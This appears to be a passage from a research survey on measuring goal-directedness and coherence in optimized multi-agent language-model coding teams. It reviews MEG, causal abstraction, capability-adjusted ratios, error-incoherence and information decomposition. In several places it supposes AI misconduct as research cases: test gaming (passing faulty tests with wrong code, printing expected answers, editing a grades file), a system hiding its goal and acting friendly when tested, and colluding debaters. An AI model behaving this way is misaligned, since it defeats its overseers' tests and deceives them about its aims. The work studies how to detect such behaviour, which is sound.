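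MacDermott and colleagues guard against fitted goals by limiting what a goal can be about. For example, a goal that can only be about the speed of the delivered program cannot reward the approvals themselves. Without such a limit, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score, because its goal could be to act exactly as it does. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative.

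An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how much freedom is left even with the limit. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares to reach a goal square worth +10, while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff worth −10. The agent mostly made the best move but had a 10% chance of moving at random. It scored 2.4 when measured against this reward, and 26.1 when a small neural network searched for whichever goal predicted it best. Part of the gap probably comes from how MEG models mistakes. Noisily rational policies rarely make disastrous moves, but a random move beside a cliff often is disastrous, so the true goal predicted the agent poorly. The network could find a goal under which those moves were less bad. Language-model agents may also make mistakes regardless of how serious the consequences are, in which case a low score for the stated goal would not prove that the team lacks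 it.

A goal found by computer search can still be informative if the researcher fits it on some tasks and tests it on others. If the goal only describes what the team did on the first set, it should predict the team's behavior poorly on the second.

The score for the true goal also depends on how difficult the task is. In the same grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and each time scored a policy that was optimal for it. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The score for the goal found by search stayed at about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true goal did. A team that gets easier requests at its tenth checkpoint could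 therefore seem to lose a goal that it still serves perfectly.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid the search for a goal altogether. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from pursuing a random goal with how likely it is to arise by chance:

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

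A policy that is nearly optimal for many different goals gets a high ratio. Another version draws only sparse goals, which reward a few states of the world and leave the rest near zero, so that convoluted goals can't explain everything. Nobody can check every possible reward, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier, a program that learns to tell policies that came from a reward from policies that didn't, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a policy a 90% chance of having come from a reward, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

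Xu and Rivera tried this in ten thousand random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put. Policies made for a reward stayed put less often and reached more states. Xu and Rivera then trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. They used either every token (piece of text) in each answer, as a stand-in for dense rewards, or only one or ten random tokens, as a stand-in for sparse rewards. Their classifier used the models' internal activity as input. After learning from models trained on one set of problems, it ranked models trained on another set in the expected order.

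This falls well short of measuring a language model's goals. The classifier detected how sparse the training signal was, and a model that learns to predict a few random tokens is not obviously more goal-directed than one that learns to predict them all. Applying the method to multi-agent systems would also take a lot of compute, because the classifier would need examples of many teams optimized for random goals. And because the method doesn't identify the goal, it cannot show that ten checkpoints share the same one. Random goals are still useful as a baseline. A researcher who finds that the goal of speed predicts a team's decisions can check how well a few hundred random goals predict them.

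### Replacing the team with one agent

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. A goal may also predict well only because it correlates with the real one in those situations. They suggest that future work could measure MEG under interventions, which means deliberately changing something and seeing how the system responds. The causal theory of collective agency by Jørgensen and colleagues centres on interventions.

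The theory compares a detailed model of a group with a simple one. The detailed model contains every agent and shows how each would change its policy if the circumstances or the other agents' policies changed. The simple model has a single agent in place of the group. A translation $\tau$ turns results in the detailed model into results in the simple one, and a translation $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

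$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big)$$

for every intervention $y$ that the translation covers, where $V$ and $V^*$ are the results in the two models. For example, suppose the client moves to a slower server. In the detailed model, the manager rewrites the tickets, the coders change libraries and the reviewer becomes stricter. In the simple model, one agent that wants fast programs picks the best program for a slow server. If both models give the same probabilities for what the client receives, after this change and every other, we lose nothing by treating the team as one agent.

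The actor-critic pair meets this condition. In the single-step version, action $i$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_i$ and otherwise to state 0, and the two states bring a reward with probabilities $r_1$ and $r_0$. An accurate critic predicts a reward of $s_i r_1 + (1-s_i) r_0$ for action $i$, and the actor takes the action with the higher prediction. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.2 and action 1 with a probability of 0.9, while state 1 brings a reward 60% of the time and state 0 brings one 10% of the time. The predictions are 0.20 and 0.55, so the actor takes action 1. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the accurate predictions become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent whose goal was to get the reward would make the same choices in both cases. If the critic didn't update its predictions after the swap,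 the actor would keep choosing action 1, and the single-agent model would wrongly predict action 0.

Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if some change in circumstances would make it respond differently to the same inputs. This excludes goals that rule nothing out. They prove that if every member of a group has a fixed policy that does not respond to changes elsewhere, and the simple model keeps all the information about the group's inputs, then the group also has a fixed policy and cannot be a non-trivial agent. Under these conditions, four agents that follow fixed scripts do not form a goal-pursuing team in this sense, however good their program is.

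Read strictly, the theorem seems to apply to more than scripts. A checkpoint's weights don't change while it runs, so the same text always produces the same distribution of replies. If a researcher counts everything the agents read as an input, even a team that adapts skilfully to each change it reads about has a fixed policy, and so is not an agent under the theorem. To avoid this, the researcher can treat the news of a slower server as a change in circumstances rather than an input. MacDermott and colleagues criticize a closely related method, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, for the same kind of ambiguity. In the mouse and cheese example, whether that method finds an agent depends on how the researcher labels the variables.

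Agents that respond to everything and share a goal can still fail to form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with a shared payoff. Both earn 2 if they both choose option B, 1 if they both choose option A, and nothing if they choose differently. If each agent makes its best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck on A, because neither gains by switching alone. One agent in control of both choices would always pick B. The single-agent model therefore fails, because it predicts only B when the pair could settle on either option. The model works if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Similarly, two coding agents trained on a shared reward may stay with an outdated library because each expects the other to.

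### When a country behaves like one agent

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tested an approximate match. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. Interventions such as taxes or campaigns reduce the citizens' taste for pollution by different amounts. The detailed model works out how all the citizens vote in response. The simple model treats country $c$ as one agent with the utility function

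$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ describe its preferences. From 1,000 interventions, a neural network learned how changes in the citizens' tastes translate into changes in the country's. Jørgensen and colleagues then compared its predictions on 500 new interventions with a baseline that always predicts the pollution level without any intervention.

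| Voting rule | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their tastes honestly, and picks the pollution level with the greatest total benefit. The citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form as the country's, so the one-agent model is exactly right for this rule. The small remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. There is no such proof for the median vote, but a country that uses it behaves almost as much like one agent.

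Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country. Each decision perfectly follows one person's preferences, but those preferences change from draw to draw, so no agent with fixed preferences fits them all. The coding team that took its priorities from whichever example came first had the same problem. Some of the error is unavoidable because no fixed prediction can match every random draw, and the baseline does badly for the same reason.

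The citizens were the same under all the rules, so the differences come from how each rule combines their wishes. That is encouraging for research on workflow search, which also changes how members' contributions are combined without changing the members. But the researchers wrote the citizens' utility functions and gave the countries a utility function of the same form, and nobody has such a function for a language-model agent.

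Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only in an appendix, where they suggest applications but report no experiments. Their main example is debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debaters who colluded would in effect be one agent with some other aim, so a proof that they cannot form one would be reassuring. They also suggest relaxing the requirement that agents respond optimally to one another, so that the theory covers nearly optimal agents too. They warn that the theory describes agents who have settled into stable responses to one another, not how agents learn. A researcher could apply it separately to each checkpoint of a jointly trained team, but it would not capture agents whose strategies keep cycling.

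### A score that depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it, and a different model would give a different score. Much of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player might want just to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a grid might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in that one grid fits all three.

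They also describe cases where the score is uninformative. In a grid without cheese, every move serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, and the same is true of reaching a black hole when every path ends in it. MEG is zero when no available move changes the result. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that does not. That is true, but the fault lies in the test environment, and MacDermott and colleagues already say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none. A coding team given an impossible request would also score zero, whether or not it had the goal of fulfilling the request.

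The conclusion about objectivity seems right, but it is less of a problem for the hypothesis about optimization, which is comparative. A researcher who keeps the candidate goals, the tasks and the list of actions the same can find out whether the fit improves between the first checkpoint and the tenth, even though the level of the score depends on those choices. The comparison is unreliable only if the direction of the change depends on them too. For example, the fit to speed might rise when the researcher sorts the reviewer's replies into "approve" and "return", but fall when "return with a reason" is a separate action. The rise would then be a product of the sorting. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the analysis with several reasonable lists of actions.

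Looking inside the agents would not remove the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier used activity instead of raw weights and was meant to detect a kind of training instead of a particular goal. Even so, a team's goal would be harder to find this way, because a goal that belongs to the team and to none of its members need not be stored inside any one of them.

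Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in suitable settings. They would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and look for patterns such as persistence as the constraints change, without defining a goal first. Such simulations would be a good source of interventions. But someone still has to decide what counts as persistence, which is hard without some idea of what the agents are persisting in.

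### Which goals to fix in advance

Researchers have to list the candidate goals before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that fits. For the coding team, the list should include at least the stated task (building a delivery scheduler), the training score (the share of tests passed), and each role's own goal. The manager's goal may be only to close tickets, the coders' to finish the work in their tickets, and the reviewer's to send back long functions. If these separate goals predict the team's behaviour better than any shared goal does, the team is a set of specialists and there is little reason to call it one agent.

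All of these goals predict much the same behaviour on ordinary requests, so the researcher needs requests on which they conflict, such as one with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. A team pursuing the stated task should deliver the correct program and report the fault, while a team pursuing the training score should write wrong code to pass the test. If each member pursues only its role's goal, the coder may write what the ticket asks for and the reviewer may approve it because its functions are short, without either of them dealing with the faulty test.

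Suppose the researcher records 200 equally important decisions, each between two actions. In 100 of them, the same action is best for both the stated task and the training score. In the other 100, the best actions differ. In each group, the team takes the best action for the training score 95 times. The training score predicts 95% of all the decisions, which gives it a MEG of 0.714 bits per decision. The stated task predicts 95 decisions in the first group and 5 in the second, half of the total, so its MEG is zero. If the researcher had recorded only the first group, both goals would have scored 0.714. They would also have tied at 0.714 with only the second group, because MEG counts avoiding a goal as much as pursuing it. The researcher needs both kinds of decision, and should use the version of MEG that is negative for systems that do worse than chance.

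To compare a shared goal with the roles' own goals, the researcher should fit the values of $\beta$ on some requests and compare the predictions on others, because four goals, each with its own $\beta$, can fit more behaviour by luck than one goal with one $\beta$. The most informative decisions are those in which an agent gives up its own goal for the shared one. If the reviewer normally returns long functions but approves one that makes the program much faster, the shared goal of speed predicts the approval and the reviewer's own goal does not.

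Some goals remain hard to separate even then. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions can affect a later result only through an earlier one, they fit some goal about the earlier result at least as well as any goal about the later one. If the coding team wanted high grades and could influence them only through the tests, its decisions would fit some goal about the tests at least as well as the goal of high grades. We could tell the two apart only if the team found another way to raise its grades, such as editing the file that stores them. The team might also pursue a goal that is not on the list. One sign of this would be that every listed goal predicts badly, while a goal found by search keeps predicting well on new requests.

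The researcher should report the score for every listed goal at every checkpoint. During optimization, a team might drift from the stated task towards passing tests by any means. A researcher who tracked only the stated task would then conclude that the team was becoming less goal-directed, when it was actually pursuing a different goal more consistently.

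## How can a rise in coherence be told apart from a rise in capability?

Optimization raises a team's grades, and most measures of goal-directedness rise with them. If the reviewer gets better at recognizing fast programs and makes the right decision 95% of the time instead of 80%, its MEG more than doubles, even though it may pursue speed no harder than before. A researcher who plots such a measure over ten checkpoints will probably see it rise and learn little beyond what the grades already showed.

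Two groups have tried to measure coherence separately from capability. One divides a system's performance by what the system could have achieved. The other ignores how many errors a system makes and checks only whether it makes the same ones each time.

### Dividing by what the system could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use the capabilities it has towards a given goal. They object that earlier measures, including MEG, mostly track task performance. (Tom Everitt worked on both.) Their own measure is a ratio:

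$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average score on the task, and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score of random actions. $R_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the highest average score that any policy with the agent's level of capability could get. A ratio of 1 means the agent scored as high as its capability allows, and 0 means it did no better than random actions. An unskilled agent can still have a ratio of 1 on a task it does badly.

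Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from smaller tasks. Their agents work in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. An agent can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the simplest of the four main tasks, the agent must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Measuring repeatedly helps, because averaging 16 readings of an 8 cm block cuts the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

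Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to state the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then draws errors from this record, applies them to the blocks of the main task, and picks the two that look tallest. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm high, and the errors make them look like 8.8, 7.4 and 7.8. The simulation picks the first and the third, so its tower is 16.5 cm high instead of 17. The average height over 10,000 draws is the ceiling, which is the height we would expect from a model that measures as carefully during the main task as it does when measuring is its only job.

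The other main tasks work the same way with more parts. In one, the agent knows the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, all since superseded. Most performed below what their capabilities allowed, often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet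 and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

The ratio separates things that the raw scores mix. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its ratio was lower. No model solved the planning and building task perfectly, yet two had ratios close to 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the ratio reflects something about the model and not just the task.

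In the result most relevant to workflow search, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed. A search that rewrites prompts could therefore make a team more goal-directed without making any of its members more capable.

### Which ceiling to use for a team

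Everitt and colleagues tested single models, and a team raises a question that their experiments did not: whose capabilities set the ceiling?

Take the coding team again, and let its score be the share of requests that end in a working program. Suppose the team chooses from a fixed list of options at each step, and a team that chose at random would succeed 20% of the time. At the first checkpoint, the manager splits a request correctly in 95% of separate tests, and each coder writes a correct half in 92%. If these successes are independent, the ceiling is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.80. The team actually succeeds on 0.50 of its requests. By the tenth checkpoint, the manager's figure has risen to 98% and the coders' to 97%, which puts the ceiling at about 0.92, and the team succeeds on 0.56. The ratios are

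$$\frac{0.50-0.20}{0.80-0.20} = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.56-0.20}{0.92-0.20} = 0.5$$

The grades went up because the members got better at their jobs, but the team still achieves only half of what their abilities make possible.

Those figures came from testing each agent with the prompt and tools it had at that checkpoint. But suppose the optimization was a workflow search that gave the manager a checklist and the coders some worked examples, and left the models alone. A researcher who tests the members outside the workflow, with neutral prompts, will find the same ceiling of 0.80 at both checkpoints. The ratio at the tenth is then

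$$\frac{0.56-0.20}{0.80-0.20} = 0.6$$

From the same runs of the same team, one researcher reports no change and the other reports that goal-directedness rose by a fifth.

The two ceilings differ in whether they count the checklist as part of the team's capability. It should count if the question is about the system as a whole, because the workflow is part of the system and the checklist lets the system do something it couldn't do reliably before. The system's own subtask scores are therefore the better ceiling for testing the hypothesis. With the members' ceiling, any successful change to the workflow would count as a gain in goal-directedness, even one that only pools the members' knowledge better. A team that pools knowledge very well could exceed that ceiling, giving a ratio above 1, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a sign that someone has misjudged the agent's capabilities.

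The system's own subtask scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a real gain in goal-directedness. If optimization makes the coders try harder at everything, they will try harder in the separate tests too, so the ceiling will rise along with the team's performance and the ratio won't show the gain. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, and their results support this for block tasks. The assumption is less safe for the coders, because writing half a program is a larger job than measuring one block. One remedy is to run each separate test with several prompts, including encouraging ones, and use the best result, since the ceiling is meant to be a maximum anyway.

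Agents trained only as a team may get worse at working alone. If the ceiling fell from 0.80 to 0.70 while the team still succeeded half the time, the ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 with no change in how the team handles real requests. To avoid this, the separate tests should give each agent the kind of ticket or message it normally receives from the other agents.

The members' errors may not be independent either, because both coders are often copies of one model and may fail on the same requests. If they always failed together, the ceiling at the first checkpoint would be 0.95 × 0.92, or 0.87, and the ratio would be 0.45 instead of 0.5. The researcher can account for this by testing both coders on halves of the same requests and sampling their results in pairs.

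It seems best to report the ratio under both ceilings. If it rises only under the members' ceiling, the workflow has probably made the team more able. A rise under the system's own ceiling means the team's results have improved faster than its parts, which is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. However, cheating could also cause this rise. A team that prints the expected test answers might score 0.98 against a ceiling of 0.92, for a ratio of 1.07, because the subtasks did not include cheating.

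The ratio has two further limits. It covers only the goal in the prompt, so a team that has come to strongly pursue a different goal will look less goal-directed. It is also an average, so it can't distinguish a team that does a mediocre job in every run from one that does its best in half of them and achieves little in the rest.

### Sorting errors by whether they repeat

The difference between those two teams would show up in how much their results vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from a standard result in statistics:

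$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Someone runs the same system many times on the same question. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of the individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, over a set of questions, that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

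Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. It runs from 0, where the system makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it steadily pursued the wrong goal, to 1, where its mistakes cancel out on average. Because it is a share, a system can make fewer errors overall and still have a higher error-incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues measured it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (broad knowledge). They also included SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair, and questionnaires about safety-relevant attitudes such as self-preservation. Each system answered each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, it answered each question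 three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt.

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer answers had markedly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but almost the same accuracy.

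Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on the easier MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

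The most important result for teams is that averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32.

Suppose a team's squared bias is 0.10 and its variance is 0.30, so its error-incoherence is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The developers then run the team three times on each request and average the results. Variance falls to 0.10, squared bias stays at 0.10, and error-incoherence falls to 0.50. The system has become more consistent, but no agent has a new goal and the agents cooperate no more than before. A workflow search may well make such a change on its own, as AFlow did when it added steps that combine several answers.

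Suppose the developers train the original team instead, and this cuts squared bias from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.30 to 0.20. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.22. The team is more accurate and varies less from run to run, yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.91 (0.20/0.22). Anyone who treated error-incoherence as a measure of the team's overall coherence would conclude that training had made the team less coherent. Researchers who use this measure should also report bias and variance separately.

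### How far the measure escapes capability

Pass-or-fail tests make the link with capability plain. Take a single unit test that the team's program passes with probability $p$. Its average error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On one test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate, so a team that improves from 40% to 80% doubles its error-incoherence. Over many tests, it depends on how the failures are spread across the tests. Error-incoherence is 0 if half the tests always pass and the other half always fail, but 0.5 if every test passes in half of the runs. The overall pass rate is 50% in both cases.

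Voting can therefore raise error-incoherence as well as lower it. The majority vote described earlier raises accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 70% to about 78%. If the answers are scored like a unit test, it also raises error-incoherence from 0.70 to 0.78, even though separate runs agree more often.

None of this accounts for the finding about length, because long reasoning goes with lower accuracy, and on any single test lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence. But pass rates are bound to change over ten checkpoints, so a trend across them needs careful interpretation.

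The formula also treats each test separately. Suppose two teams each face ten tests of speed and ten of readability, and each test passes in half of a team's runs. Every run by the first team passes all the tests of one kind and none of the other, while every run by the second passes a random ten. Error-incoherence is 0.5 for both, although the first team pursues something definite in each run and the second doesn't.

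One of the paper's authors conceded a similar point after publication, in a comment on a critical post by the blogger RobertM (2026), *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The author thought that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other is a separate question, which the paper did not study. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", which the revised paper changes to "error-incoherence".

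RobertM's strongest objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they preferred a different target. Similarly, a team that always delivers slow programs might prefer short code or might not know how to write fast code, and the measure records bias either way. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave in a particular way. That is true, but it means that splitting the error leaves capability and goals mixed together in the bias.

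RobertM also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it hardly ever errs, and he saw no reason to feel safe from it. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would vary from run to run. He accepted that the measure covers only the makeup of the errors, not how consistent successful runs are with one another. This is a serious gap for the hypothesis about optimized teams. As a team improves, most of its runs succeed, so if it has acquired a common goal, most of the evidence will be in those runs.

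Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagreed about a system that hides a goal of its own. Sohl-Dickstein expected the goal to show up as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. RobertM expected the system to look friendly as long as someone was measuring it. RobertM seems to be right if the system can tell when it is being tested, and in that case no statistic computed from the test would reveal the hidden goal.

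*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result about length. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can make nearly all of them look plausible. Longer answers would then vary more for any model, because of the questions. Splitting the answers at the median doesn't rule this out, because the models still determine how long they reason.

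A researcher can avoid part of the problem by setting run length directly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of agents that use tools in several languages, found that length correlated so closely with run-to-run variation that length and difficulty explained the data equally well. The researchers then told two models to take at most two actions, at least five, or at least eight, with the tasks and all other settings unchanged. One model's average rose from 2.9 actions to 9.1. The same method would suit optimized teams. A workflow search that adds a second reviewer lengthens every run, so researchers should also test the first and tenth checkpoints under the same step limits, in case longer runs alone explain a change in variance.

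Variation can also be harmless. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a perfectly coherent agent will give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it doesn't care about the outcome. They wrote 175 short questions that have one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and a second model sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the groups:

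$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all 20 answers are compatible, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly into two camps, $H$ is 0.69, and $e^H$ is 2, the effective number of positions. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions. Models that other researchers had trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, scored between 0.10 and 0.85 higher. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size.

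This approach needs no right answer, and it counts successful runs. It also helps with the coding team that passes the tests sometimes with fast code and sometimes with short code. If the client has expressed no preference, the team may be indifferent, and the variation is no evidence against a shared goal of passing the tests. If the client has asked for speed and half the runs deliver slow, short code, the variation is stronger evidence of incoherence. But capability can affect this measure too. The two least consistent models that Graham and colleagues tested had also lost 16 and 20 points on GSM8K, which the researchers acknowledge may confound the comparison.

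### Changing the surroundings and looking inside

If no single measure can remove the effect of capability, researchers can combine several kinds of evidence about the same agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose task was to reach a goal square on a grid. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything, and the researchers could compute the best move from every square.

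They began with ordinary capability tests, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares with few or many walls. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes alter how the task looks but not how hard it is, and the model's performance did not change significantly. The model was evidently responding to the position of the goal and not to an accidental feature, such as the goal usually being on the right.

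A third set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The trials with the door could not have distinguished such a habit from planning towards the goal, because either would lead the model to fetch the key.

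Finally, Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented the grid by training a small network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what each square contained. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it located the walls poorly. The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map the probe produced. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were optimal on this map, ranging from 37% in the most maze-like grids to 88% in fairly open ones. Much of what looked like weak pursuit of the goal might therefore have been a poor sense of where things were.

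The 58% should be read with some caution. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would count as optimal on even a badly mistaken map by chance. Across all its moves, the model also did slightly better on the real grid (about 87% optimal) than on the decoded map (82.5%), when we would expect the reverse if it acts on that map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to pick one goal position when the model's own representation is blurred. Allowing the probe several candidate positions raised the figure, but partly because more possible goals make more moves count as optimal. They also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, which worked only when they altered every layer at once. It is still unclear whether the decoded map guides the moves.

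The changed environments could be adapted to a team fairly easily. A researcher could swap the two coders' tickets, rename the client's files, or turn a request about delivery vans into one about school buses. If the tenth checkpoint does better than the first only on the original versions, the optimization has fitted the team to the benchmark. The team that took its priorities from whichever example came first would fail a similar test that changes only the order of the examples. To replicate the useless key, the researcher could leave a profiler available when the client wants a small script that will run once. A team that pursues what the client needs should ignore the profiler, unlike one that has only learned to run it.

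The probes would be harder to use because they need access to each model's internal activity, which companies don't offer for commercial models. A team also has no single place that holds its representation of the situation. The manager may have information that the coders lack, such as the client's move to a slower server, so probing each agent would find several different representations.

Researchers can apply the idea behind the probes without using them, because most of what an agent in a team knows about the request is in the messages and files it has read. Suppose a coder picks a library that runs badly on the new server, and its ticket never mentioned the move to that server. If the goal was a fast program, the choice was right given only the ticket but wrong given everything the team had read. A researcher can score every decision against what that agent knew, and again against what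 the whole team knew.

Suppose the agents' choices are the best ones for speed in 90% of cases given their own information, but in only 60% given the team's. The members are then pursuing speed but missing information that their teammates have. If the second figure climbs to 85% by the tenth checkpoint while the first stays at 90%, the team has become easier to predict as a single agent pursuing fast programs, because its messages now reach the members who need them. On the behavioural view, that is a real gain in collective coherence, even though no member pursues the goal any harder. If both figures rise together, improved coding ability could explain it, and the researcher would need the separate tests to find out.

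## Are the agents coordinating or only working side by side?

To score a team's goal-directedness, a researcher has to name a goal or search for one. Information theory offers a more basic test that needs no goal. It checks whether the agents' joint behaviour predicts anything that no single agent's behaviour does.

### Information that only the pair carries

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

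$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures our uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once we know $X$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose two coders each pick one of two software libraries by tossing a coin, and the program runs if and only if the picks match. Learning either pick alone gives us 0 bits of information about whether the program runs, because the other pick is still equally likely to match it or not. Learning both picks tells us whether it runs, which is 1 bit. All of that information is synergy, meaning that it is available only from the two picks together.

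Suppose the client wants either a fast program or a short one, with equal probability, and both coders have read the request. We can work out which the client wants from either coder's work alone, so this bit of information is redundant. If only one coder had read the request, the bit would be unique to that coder.

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that two sources carry about a target into these parts:

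$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

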